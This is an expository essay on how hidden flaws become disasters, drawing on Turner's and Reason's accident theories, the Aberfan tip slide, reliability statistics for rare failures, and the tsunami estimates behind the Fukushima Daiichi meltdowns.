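# What Turns Hidden Flaws into Disasters: Triggers in Engineered and Social Systems, and in AI

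## Latent conditions and how disasters build up

Many disasters come from flaws that sat in a system for years without hurting anyone. Accident researchers call such a flaw a latent condition. It may lie in a design, a procedure or the way an organisation divides up its work. It becomes harmful when other circumstances combine with it, and the change in circumstances that makes this happen is the trigger. Much of the thinking behind these terms comes from the British sociologist Barry Turner, who published his main work in the 1970s, and the British psychologist James Reason, who took up the subject in the 1980s.

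On 21 October 1966, a heap of coal waste slid down a mountainside in South Wales and buried a junior school and a row of houses in the village of Aberfan. The slide killed 144 people, 116 of them children, according to People's Collection Wales' *The Aberfan Tribunal*. The heap, Tip 7, belonged to the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's coal mines. The board began tipping there in 1958, partly over springs, and for eight years the village below came to no harm. Then, after three weeks of heavy rain, about 140,000 cubic yards (110,000 cubic metres) of waste came down, according to the encyclopedia entry *Aberfan disaster*.

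Latent conditions can be visible. The springs at Aberfan were on the maps, and village boys had played in them, according to *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster*. At the Tribunal, the official inquiry, the chairman asked whether he could have failed to see the stream if he had walked up the mountainside before Tip 7 was begun. A witness replied, "You could not fail to see it, my lord," in an exchange reprinted in *Aberfan remembered* (2016). *Disaster Incubation*, Ansell's short overview of the field, also notes that the factors that build up to a disaster can be in plain view, amid neglect or fatalism.

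### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished between active and latent failures. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until it combines with what Reason called local triggering factors. Designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff produce most latent failures, far from the accident in time and place. Reason later changed "latent failure" to "latent condition" on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Wreathall explained to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of Reason's models, that a decision can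 create a dangerous condition without having been an error.

Reason's central claim was that operators are rarely the main instigators of a disaster and often supply only the local trigger. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. Leaving the doors open was an active failure, but the crew was short-handed and overworked, and managers were pressing hard for the ship to keep to its docking schedule at Dover. The bow also sat low in the water that day because of an unusually high tide and a berth that did not suit the ship. Punishing the crew and changing nothing else would leave the next crew with the same ship, berth and timetable.

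Reason backed the claim with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of them, design deficiencies 33% and manufacturing deficiencies 7%. He concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That figure matches one sub-category, failure to follow procedures, which accounted for 16% of the human performance problems. If the figure comes from there, it excludes operators' misjudgements that analysts filed under poor training or miscommunication, and so depends in good part on how they classified the causes.

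Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", agents that live in a body without making it ill until stress or some outside factor combines with them. He assumed that all systems carry some pathogens, and that the more a system carries, the more likely it is that some combination of them will meet the triggers needed for an accident. He also assumed that complex and opaque systems carry more pathogens, though simple systems need fewer to fail because they have fewer defences, and that people higher in an organisation can introduce more of them.

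The Swiss cheese model began as a sketch in a pub in 1987, when Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added holes. In the 1990 paper, the planes stand for the parts of any productive organisation: decision makers, line management, preconditions such as trained staff and sound equipment, the productive work itself, and the defences. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in a simplified drawing for the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. Each slice is a layer of defence, and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident can happen only when a path runs through a hole in every slice.

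Latent conditions can make a disaster far more likely than a plant's design suggests. Suppose a plant has three defences, each of which fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others. All three should fail together only one time in a million. But if someone disconnected one of them years ago and another never worked, the real figure is one in a hundred, and nobody will notice the difference until the third one fails. Hopkins (2023) argues in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and hardly ever because something wildly improbable occurred.

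### Turner's stages, applied to Aberfan

Reason's picture shows the system at the moment of the accident, but Turner was more interested in the years before it. He worked from the reports of public inquiries, comparing three of them in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), and published his book *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. He defined a disaster as an event, concentrated in time and space, that threatens a society or a fairly self-sufficient part of it. It has major unintended consequences and results from the collapse of precautions that people had until then accepted as adequate. (The teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres* give this definition in Portuguese.) On this view, a disaster is partly a collapse of beliefs. Turner divided the course of a disaster into six stages, most of which are reprinted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*.

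He began with a "notionally normal" state, in which people share beliefs about the world and its hazards and follow precautions that fit those beliefs. At Aberfan, people believed that a tip might slip but would not reach the village. In *Aberfan*, the landslide specialist Petley (2016) recounts from the Tribunal's report that the vast majority of witnesses denied ever having thought that a slip could reach the village.

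The next stage is the incubation period, Turner's best-known idea, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs pile up and people overlook or misread them. At Aberfan this stage was long. In December 1939, after heavy rain, a tip at Cilfynydd, five miles away, slid about 1,400 feet, across a main road and past the bed of the River Taff. An engineer at the company that owned the tip wrote a memorandum on sliding tips that month. The Tribunal considered it full of common sense and thought there would probably have been no disaster in 1966 if people had heeded it, but it stayed in a drawer until 1965. In 1944 Tip 4, above Aberfan itself, slid about 500 metres and left a scar that anyone in the valley could see. Tip 7 was nevertheless built on top of the springs and waste from earlier slips, and it slipped in 1963. In the six months before the disaster, its foot moved 20 to 30 feet downhill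 and its top sank repeatedly, a few times by 10 to 12 feet.

Turner's third stage is the precipitating event, which combines with the accumulated discrepancies and exposes a gap in defences that people had thought secure. At Aberfan, rain is the obvious candidate, and the physics fits. Loose waste stays on a slope because its grains press on one another and friction resists sliding. Water under pressure between the grains carries part of the load, which reduces that friction. The Tribunal's expert, the soil engineer A. W. Bishop, found that water pressure had started the movement in this way (Petley 2016, *Aberfan*, part 2). Once the waste began to shear, most of its weight could shift suddenly to the water between the grains, and the heap lost nearly all its frictional strength and flowed.

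Bishop added that, because the tip already had an old slip surface inside it, the pressure "need not have been very large". His explanation also does not depend on any mistake by the men working on the tip that morning. After studying accident reports such as the one on the space shuttle *Challenger*, Reason allowed for cases like this by adding a second path to his diagrams, in which management decisions breach the defences without any active failure.

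Onset, the fourth stage, took minutes. In the fifth, rescue and salvage, people make rapid, improvised changes to what they believe and do. Cledwyn Hughes (1967), the Secretary of State for Wales, later told the House of Commons of the desperate efforts of those nearby. The sixth and last stage is a full readjustment of beliefs. Public inquiries contribute to it by turning a problem that nobody had properly framed into a well-defined one that rules can deal with. The Tribunal sat for 76 days. The argument over whether Tip 7 had slid in 1963 lasted until the 66th day, when the Coal Board's own expert witness settled it. The Board's counsel conceded only on the 74th day that the disaster need not have happened. In 1969, Parliament passed a law on the safety of tips.

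The readjustment at Aberfan was patchy, though. Nobody at the Coal Board lost a job or faced prosecution. One senior official rose to its main board after the Tribunal severely criticised his ignorance of tip stability, according to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*. Villagers wanted the remaining tips removed, and could cite a Coal Board memorandum limiting tips above homes to 20 feet. The Board refused to pay, and the charitable fund for the victims had to put £150,000 towards the work, according to Times Higher Education's *It's not too late to say sorry*.

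### What keeps the problem out of sight

Turner thought four things allow an incubation period to run on. Aberfan supplies examples of each.

Rigid beliefs come first, along with the habits of ignoring complaints from outsiders and fixing on a "decoy", a lesser problem that hides the greater one. The decoy at Aberfan seems to have been tailings, the wet, fine residue from coal washing. An older version of *Aberfan disaster* quotes a letter whose writers wanted tipping on the mountainside to stop within weeks because it was "likely to be a source of danger to Pantglas School". The Coal Board treated the 1963 slide as a run of slurry and cut back on tailings. In May 1965 an engineer reported that tailings disposal there had ceased and that "otherwise the tip remains stable". Aerial photographs later established that the 1963 movement had been a rotational slip of the tip itself, not a run of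 slurry.

Turner's second factor is the difficulty of handling information in a complicated situation, and the memorandum in the drawer is an example. The third is that precautions go out of date, or people break them without anyone noticing. The Coal Board, for example, broke its own procedures by tipping over springs. The fourth is reluctance to fear the worst, which leads people to play down a danger as it emerges.

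He also argued that large organisations have the power to define which hazards count, and can impose that definition on people who see things differently. In his view, one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster in a place that people believed to be safe unless it has time and a large organisation's resources behind it.

Reason argued that managers get quick, clear and pleasant feedback on money spent on production. Their feedback on safety spending is mostly negative, intermittent and often misleading, and it may become compelling only after a serious accident. So when the two compete in the short run, production tends to win, even if nobody involved is reckless.

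### Objections

The Swiss cheese picture shows holes in a line, but not what opens a hole or how a hole in one slice affects the next. Larouzee and Le Coze list several researchers who complained of this, some because they wanted a theory and others because they had to investigate an actual crash and could not tell what counted as a slice. People also disagree about how to read the picture. In a 2005 survey of health professionals who called themselves comfortable with it, only about half understood the arrow as a path towards an accident. Reason conceded in a 2006 paper with colleagues that no crucial experiment could refute the model, but he said he had never meant it to be scientific on that level. He had been blunter in 1990, when he wrote that the pathogen idea was "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if investigators could find latent failures only by looking back from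 a particular accident.

Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) argue in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* that latent conditions are always present and look pathogenic only after an accident. An investigator who knows the outcome can find understaffing, poor labelling and thin training in any organisation. Their main example is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in 1999. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to abandon the landing, but about four seconds later pulled back the thrust levers without saying so. The official report, which used Reason's model, also found failings in the company's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues think that one irrational act makes such failings irrelevant. That goes too far, since a crew with better wet-runway training might have stopped the aircraft even after the captain's change of mind.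 But they are right that investigators could have found similar failings at an airline whose aircraft had stayed on the runway.

Hindsight bias is partly a problem of missing comparisons. Charles Perrow, the American sociologist behind normal accident theory, observed that investigators examine only systems that failed, never those with the same characteristics that did not. This problem affects Aberfan less than most cases because so many of the warnings were written down before 1966. Even so, a list of tips that slid does not show how many others stood over springs for decades without sliding. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge they did not have.

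The model's harshest critics object to its idea of cause. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote that Reason had "reinvented the domino model", a scheme from the 1930s in which each event triggers the next until someone is hurt. In her reading, the model traces accidents to a single root cause, emphasises human error and leaves out conditions set up years before. Sidney Dekker, a safety theorist, calls the model "Newtonian" because it explains disasters by broken parts and by causes in proportion to their effects. He thinks disasters grow out of small, banal features of normal work. According to Ansell, he makes the same complaint about Turner. Dekker's alternative is drift, in which an organisation adapts to competing demands through a series of sensible steps and ends up far from the practices that kept it safe.

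Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, replied to both in 2023. He distinguishes two meanings of "cause". The fall of the first domino in a row is a *sufficient* cause, because it brings down the last one if nothing else changes. In Reason's model, each failed barrier is only a *necessary* cause. The accident happens when all the barriers fail, and any one of them would have prevented it by holding. Investigators who look for such "but-for" causes do not need to predict anything, which answers Dekker's complaint that the past does not determine the future. Hopkins thinks hindsight is a bias when the aim is to assign blame but a virtue when the aim is prevention, because it lets people see what the participants could not.

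Hopkins is plainly right about what Reason wrote. The 1990 paper describes causes "each necessary but none sufficient", and it is largely about conditions created years before an accident. Hopkins's defence of hindsight is weaker. He concedes that any accident has infinitely many but-for causes and advises picking those that someone can control. In a large organisation, that still leaves very many causes, and the test gives no way to rank them. He also grants in a footnote that barriers often depend on one another, but says this is not a flaw in the model. That may be so, but the first group of critics wanted to know how barriers come to fail together.

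### The neglected question of triggers

Reason advised safety specialists to focus on latent conditions, because anyone with access to the system and knowledge of it can look for them in advance, whereas foreseeing every local trigger is all but impossible. He thought some triggers "could and should be anticipated", but did not say which. Turner cared even less about triggers. He wrote that with so many predisposing factors in place before a disaster, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". Lauder, who has applied Turner's theory in his own book, treats the precipitating event as the moment when control is lost at a critical level. He finds this event hard to identify because the line between normal and abnormal is hard to draw.

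Young and colleagues report that by 2003 Reason had doubts about remote factors. He told two aviation conferences that their presence does not distinguish normal states from accidents, and that only factors closer to the event do. Tip 7 at Aberfan, for example, had springs under it in 1958, eight years before the disaster. If Reason is right, a manager may be able to judge from a count of latent conditions that a system is unhealthy, but not whether it will fail this year.

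Reason's examples of triggers include the unusual cold on the night before *Challenger* launched, an electrical test at Chernobyl just before the reactor's annual shutdown, and the high tide at Zeebrugge. In each case, the circumstances around an old flaw had changed to a state he called atypical but not necessarily abnormal. Neither he nor Turner gave the same attention to which of these changes trigger flaws, or to how people might foresee them.

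## Five kinds of trigger and why earlier testing does not cover them

Triggers that seem to have little in common, such as a cold night, a high tide and an electrical test before a shutdown, are easier to compare by how each one changed the conditions the system faced. Five kinds of change recur: conditions leave the range the design assumed, someone reuses a component in a new setting, the system grows or its parts become more tightly connected, adversaries arrive, or use of the system feeds back on it.

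A small model from software testing helps to tell them apart. Call any combination of inputs, loads, users and surroundings that a system might meet a condition, *x*. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of all uses in which the system meets *x*, and let *F* be the set of conditions in which it fails. The chance that a single use ends in failure is then the total of *p* over everything in *F*:

chance of failure = Σ *p*(*x*), for all *x* in *F*

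*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) uses this sum for computer programs and calls *p* the operational profile. For Tip 7 at Aberfan, *F* would be roughly the periods when water pressure inside the heap rose high enough to start it sliding. Nobody could have written down *p* or *F* for a coal tip, and even for a program, developers need considerable effort to produce a crude profile. The model is meant to explain triggers, not to calculate when a disaster will happen.

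A flaw is latent while *p* puts almost no weight on *F*. A system can therefore have the same record of years without trouble whether it would fail in hardly any conditions or in many that it has not yet encountered.

Engineers can have good reasons to leave such flaws alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can introduce a new fault, so fixing a fault that so rarely causes errors may do more harm than good. Frankl and colleagues describe fixes as worthless when normal use almost never reaches the failure, but that judgement holds only as long as *p* does not change.

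### What each trigger changes

A regime shift changes *p* from outside the system. The system and its users behave as before, but their environment now produces conditions that used to be rare, as three weeks of heavy rain did at Aberfan. The shift may last a day or be permanent. It does harm only if it raises the probability of *F*, and many shifts don't.

Reuse exposes a component to new conditions by moving it, as when engineers carried guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket over to Ariane 5. In the model, this is the same as a regime shift, since a new *p* replaces the old one. But unlike a drought, reuse is something people decide to do, so they can ask beforehand how the new conditions differ from the old.

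Growth can make failures more frequent without changing *p*, because more use gives a fault more chances to occur. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years on one machine will occur about once a day across 1.8 million machines in similar use. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from aviation, where critical systems are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even if a system just meets that requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

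Growth can also make failures coincide. Suppose a thousand copies of a system each fail on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, about one is down on a typical day and the others can cover for it. If they share a flaw and all encounter the condition that triggers it on the same day, all thousand go down at once. The average number of failures per day is unchanged, but on that day there is no backup. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Tight coupling, in which disturbances spread quickly between connected parts with little slack to stop them, has a similar effect because one part's failure becomes a condition its neighbours have to cope with.

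Designers have tried to prevent common-mode failure in software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much this depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they run once a second for an hour, the chance that two or more fail together is about one in a hundred million, provided their failures are independent. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

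The best-known experiment on the question, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to make mistakes on the same ones. In the model's terms, the versions' failure sets overlap. This at least partly answers critics of the Swiss cheese picture who asked how barriers come to fail together.

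An adversary picks *x* from *F* on purpose, so it no longer matters how rarely ordinary users encounter the condition. The closest match in Frankl and colleagues' paper is the "debug tester", who ignores the operational profile and tries the inputs that seem most likely to break the program. A perfect debug tester would try only inputs that make the program fail. An attacker also looks for these inputs, but exploits the failures instead of reporting them.

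Feedback makes *p* depend on what the system does. When London's Millennium Bridge swayed, pedestrians adjusted their steps, which changed the load the bridge had to carry. Frankl and colleagues assume that a program's result on one input never depends on earlier inputs. Feedback violates the corresponding assumption about the world, that one use does not change the conditions of the next. It is also hard to reproduce in a test, because a trial with fifty users may not produce the response that fifty thousand would.

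### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails in a share *r* of its uses, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *r* to find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is close to 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%.

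Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths for new keyhole operations. They used published series of appendix and gallbladder removals that reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk of such an injury could still have been as high as four in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

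The figure is an upper bound, not a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level. The figure can also be too low, because the rule requires independent trials. Three thousand tests that are small variations on one another may provide little more information than a handful would.

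Littlewood and Strigini point out that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand, and even odds on a billion hours would require watching a billion first.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA's Langley Research Center. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

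Before testing a system, engineers know who built it, by what method, and how similar systems have done. Littlewood and Strigini find that this knowledge helps less than one would hope. If a development method has produced a good enough system ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh is good enough is 11 in 12, which is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They also calculate that someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe it will do so before the test starts. They accept that some products are very reliable, but people learned this from the records of many copies in use, after the risk had been taken.

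Some safety bodies have adjusted to these limits. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 trials without a failure could support. Any further protection had to come from other sources. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

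All these calculations assume that *p* is the same in use as in the tests. Frankl and colleagues point out that if testers don't choose inputs as they occur in actual use, the failure rate they see need not be related to the rate in use. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. In 1993 they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

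Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, tried to fill that gap. One of his two test cases was a program that computes a nuclear reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it 10,000 times on inputs that were mostly mid-range. Six of the 140 stretches of code that could run never did, because much of the program's logic deals with extreme readings. He calculated that an upper bound on the failure rate would rise 346-fold if the program then received mostly extreme readings. If the tests had spread the inputs evenly across the range, the same change would have raised the bound by only about a fifth.

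The 346 is a calculated upper bound, not an observed result, and it rests on assumptions that Bishop calls debatable, such as faults being equally likely in every line of code. But he also measured how often each of 12 known faults in the program caused a failure under different inputs. The expected failure rate rose by a large factor when he switched from mid-range inputs to evenly spread ones, but stayed within the bound he had predicted. It fell when he made the opposite switch.

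Bishop advised adding tests for the least-used code and continuing to monitor which parts of a program run after it enters service. Monitoring partly solves Reason's problem with local triggers, because an operator who watches *p* does not have to foresee them and only needs to notice that the system has started to meet conditions that nobody tested.

### A flaw that one use in a billion hits

If one in a billion uses of a service triggers a flaw, developers who run a million realistic trials before release have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it. If no trial fails, they can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below three in a million.

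At a million uses a day, the flaw appears about once every 1,000 days. The service has roughly a 70% chance of getting through its first year without a failure, which people will probably then cite as evidence that it is safe. At a billion uses a day, the same flaw appears daily, even though neither the service nor the way any one person uses it has changed.

A regime shift or a new setting could have the same effect without any growth, by making the dangerous condition a thousand times more common. Feedback could produce the same increase gradually. Suppose the service has a million uses a day and fails once in 1,000 days. If its own behaviour doubles the share of uses that hit the flaw each month, it will fail about once a day after ten months.

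An adversary searches for the flaw and triggers it as soon as the search succeeds. Guessing at random takes a billion tries on average, which a machine making a thousand tries a second can complete in under 12 days. An attacker who can read the code or learn from near misses may need far fewer. After the first success, the attacker can repeat the failure at will and tell others how to do it. The developers' bound of three in a million was correct for ordinary users but does not apply to attackers. Forecasts of rare AI model failures based on small tests face the same problem.

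### Where the classification gives out

One disaster can have several triggers. At Zeebrugge, the unusually high tide was a shift in conditions, while the berth that did not suit the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was closer to a problem of reuse. Growth also usually brings other triggers with it, since a service with a thousand times as many users will almost certainly have different kinds of user.

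The kinds also overlap. If a school drills its pupils for the test that inspectors use to judge it, that is feedback, because using the measure has changed the behaviour being measured. But the school is also looking for ways to score well without teaching better, much as an attacker looks for inputs that break a program. Whether to call this feedback or attack depends largely on how deliberate it is, and the people involved may disagree about that.

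A deeper limitation is that the model treats *F* as fixed. This suits software, which does not wear out and, as Butler and Finelli note, has its faults from the start. But physical systems corrode, and organisations cut staff or let training lapse, so the set of conditions they cannot survive grows even if *p* stays the same. Tip 7, for example, was larger and weaker in 1966 than in its first years. The model also counts all failures equally, however much harm they cause.

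A trigger is also not the sole cause of what follows, since a failure needs both a condition that belongs to *F* and a *p* that delivers it. People should work on whichever of the two they can change. For example, the Coal Board could not have stopped the rain, but it did choose where to put the tip.

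## Natural events beyond the planned range: Fukushima Daiichi and the Texas freeze

In the 1960s the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) chose a site on Japan's Pacific coast, 30 to 35 metres above the sea, for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. It dug away more than 20 metres of soil and rock so that the first four reactors could stand at 10 metres. The lower level made it cheaper to pump in seawater for cooling, made it easier to land heavy equipment, and put the foundations on firmer rock. TEPCO assumed from recent records that no flood would reach 10 metres, according to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a review by experts that the International Atomic Energy Agency brought together. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 13 metres high came ashore, and three reactors melted down.

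### How engineers choose a design basis

Nobody can build a plant to survive every conceivable flood, so its owner and regulator settle on a design basis, the range of events it is required to withstand. For a natural hazard, engineers estimate the largest event likely at the site over a period of usually around 10,000 years, then add a margin. The estimate is hard to make because written records rarely go back more than a few centuries.

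The arithmetic for clean test records also applies to historical records. If a coast has 400 years of records and no giant tsunami, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of such waves of about three per 400 years, or one every 130 years. Supporting a claim that they come less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of records without one.

An engineer who sets the design basis at the largest wave on record will tend to set it too low. Suppose the hazard never changes, the record covers 400 years and the plant will run for 40. The largest wave of those 440 years is equally likely to come in any of them, so there is a one in 11 chance that the plant will face a wave larger than any on record.

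Engineers knew of this problem when TEPCO was designing Daiichi. According to the IAEA, the usual international remedy in the 1960s and 1970s was to take the largest earthquake on record in the region, increase its magnitude, and assume it would strike at the point closest to the plant. Japanese practice left out the last two steps. Engineers could also use evidence from places with similar geology. Chile had a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in 1960 and Alaska had a magnitude 9.2 in 1964, both on the Pacific rim. The IAEA thinks planners could therefore have assumed magnitude 9 for the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan.

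The records also understated the biggest earthquakes. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that an older magnitude scale, based on waves travelling along the Earth's surface, begins to level off at around 8. The 2011 earthquake measured only 8.2 on that scale, against 9.0 or 9.1 on the modern one, which is based on the area of fault that broke multiplied by how far it slipped. Each whole step on the modern scale is about a 32-fold increase in that product. If a catalogue of past earthquakes seemed to stop near magnitude 8, the way they were measured may be part of the reason.

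### The estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO first estimated the tsunami height at 3.122 metres above the reference level at Onahama, a port 50 km to the south. All heights here for Daiichi and its two neighbours, Daini and Onagawa, use that level. The sea had reached this height at Onahama during the 1960 tsunami from Chile. TEPCO based its design on that tsunami, which came from the largest earthquake ever recorded but had weakened while crossing the Pacific.

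In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights with computer simulations. TEPCO ran 145 simulations, varying features such as the fault's position, depth and angle, and estimated a height of 5.7 metres. But the method placed large earthquakes only in zones where they had already happened, and none of those zones covered the stretch of trench directly off Fukushima, so running more simulations could not have corrected the omission.

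The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, however, concluded in 2002 that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO made what it called a trial calculation on that assumption, using the wave model of an 1896 earthquake farther north. The calculated water height was up to 10.2 metres at the shore and 15.7 metres where the water would run up at the southern end of the site. A second trial used a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869, which researchers had reconstructed from the deposits it left on land. In that calculation the water reached up to 9.2 metres and the main site stayed dry.

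| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at Daiichi | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile, 1960 | 3.1 m | Built the plant |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m | Raised seawater pumps |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 m and about 5 m | No further change |
| 2008 | Trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m at the shore; 13.7–15.7 m inundation | Asked for more study |
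| 2008 | Trial: Jogan tsunami | 8.7–9.2 m | Asked for more study |
| 2009 | Standard method, newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised pumps again |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | About 13 m; 15.5 m inundation | |

At a conference in 2006, TEPCO's analysts also presented a trial estimate that a tsunami above 10 metres would hit Daiichi about once in 100,000 to a million years. TEPCO rightly did not treat this as a real frequency. In 2001, other researchers had published evidence that large tsunamis struck Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years.

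None of these calculations changed the official design basis, which was still 3.122 metres on the day of the accident. TEPCO had made them voluntarily and did not formally submit the results to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The agency knew of the results but had not asked for them. According to Japanese reports cited by the IAEA, it had no authority to impose new requirements on a licensed plant. The agency was expecting an evaluation of tsunami safety by 2016.

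### From the wave to the meltdowns

The earthquake struck at 14:46, and the three reactors that were running shut down automatically. Shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for days afterwards. The shaking also cut all outside power. Seven transmission lines served the plant, but six ran to the same substation, and several shared pylons. One collapsed pylon cut off Units 5 and 6. Twelve emergency diesel generators then started as designed. A thirteenth was out of service for inspection.

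Up to this point the plant had coped with an earthquake stronger than its design allowed for. Peak acceleration at Unit 2 was about a quarter above even the revised design value of 2008. A report to Japan's parliament raised the possibility that the shaking had broken pipes or generators at Unit 1. The IAEA rejects this because recorded data show that the generators were lost immediately after the seawater pumps, whose loss it attributes to the tsunami. It attributes the plant's strength to the Japanese practice of calculating earthquake loads in several ways and designing for the worst result.

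Slightly exceeding a design limit can do more damage in a flood than in an earthquake. A building slightly too weak for an earthquake may crack but stay standing, whereas water that rises slightly above a doorstep can fill the basement. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, meaning that a small step past the limit does enormous damage.

The main wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. The ground had sunk by about 0.66 metres, and the water stood up to 5.5 metres deep around Units 1 to 4. It entered the buildings through doorways, equipment hatches, the generators' air intakes and the openings for pipes and cables. The seawater pumps, by the shore at an elevation of 4 metres, were submerged, so the plant could no longer pass its heat to the ocean. The generators in the basements also flooded.

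In the 1990s TEPCO had installed extra generators cooled by air instead of seawater. Two of these, for Units 2 and 4, stood on the ground floor of a separate building, and the water did not reach them. But the switchboards that connected them to the reactors were in the basement and flooded, so the generators could not deliver power. The batteries for Units 1, 2 and 4 also flooded. Unit 3's batteries, on a slightly higher floor, worked until they ran down.

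With the power gone, operators lost most of their instruments and brought some gauges back with car batteries. Over the next 72 hours the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Hydrogen exploded in the buildings of Unit 1 on 12 March, Unit 3 on 14 March and Unit 4 on 15 March. Workers did not restore an outside power line until 18 March. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 and its switchgear had survived, and the generator supplied enough power to bring Units 5 and 6 to a safe shutdown.

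This was a common-mode failure. Each reactor had at least two emergency generators in case one broke down, and the IAEA found that the arrangement formally met its safety requirements. But most of the generators, or the switchgear they relied on, were in basements that a single flood could fill.

### Two neighbouring plants

The Onagawa plant was only 80 km from the epicentre, compared with 150 km for Daiichi, and met a wave of about the same height. The water did not reach its main buildings, which stood at 14.8 metres. The National Research Council attributes the outcome to good design for earthquakes and tsunamis. That is fair, but the plant stood much higher than the original official estimate required. Its 1970 permit assumed a tsunami of only 2 to 3 metres, no higher than the figure for Daiichi. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, raised the estimate to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in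 2002, both still below the level of the main buildings.

Even so, Onagawa escaped only narrowly. The land near the plant sank by more than a metre, which left less than a metre to spare. Seawater also entered the basement of one reactor building and disabled two generators, but three others kept running, and one of the five outside power lines had survived the earthquake.

Daini, another TEPCO plant, is about 12 km south of Daiichi. The wave there was about 9 metres high, below the main ground level of 12 metres, but water ran up at the southern end of the site and stood 2 to 3 metres deep beside Unit 1. The flooding disabled most of the emergency generators and seawater pumps. But one outside power line kept working, so the operators could still read their instruments and control equipment. Over the next 36 hours, staff replaced damaged pump motors and laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable.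 All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

The National Research Council thinks Daini could have fared far worse if it had lost that last line. Daini was also lucky in how the waves arrived. TEPCO's later studies suggest that several sets of waves, from different parts of the fault, reached Daiichi at almost the same time and reinforced one another, which did not happen at Daini.

### Why TEPCO waited

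TEPCO staff gave the National Research Council's committee three reasons for not acting at once on the 2008 trial calculations. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. Neither the civil engineers' society nor the government agencies assumed that one could start there. Nobody had established the source of the Jogan tsunami, so the company wanted more surveys first.

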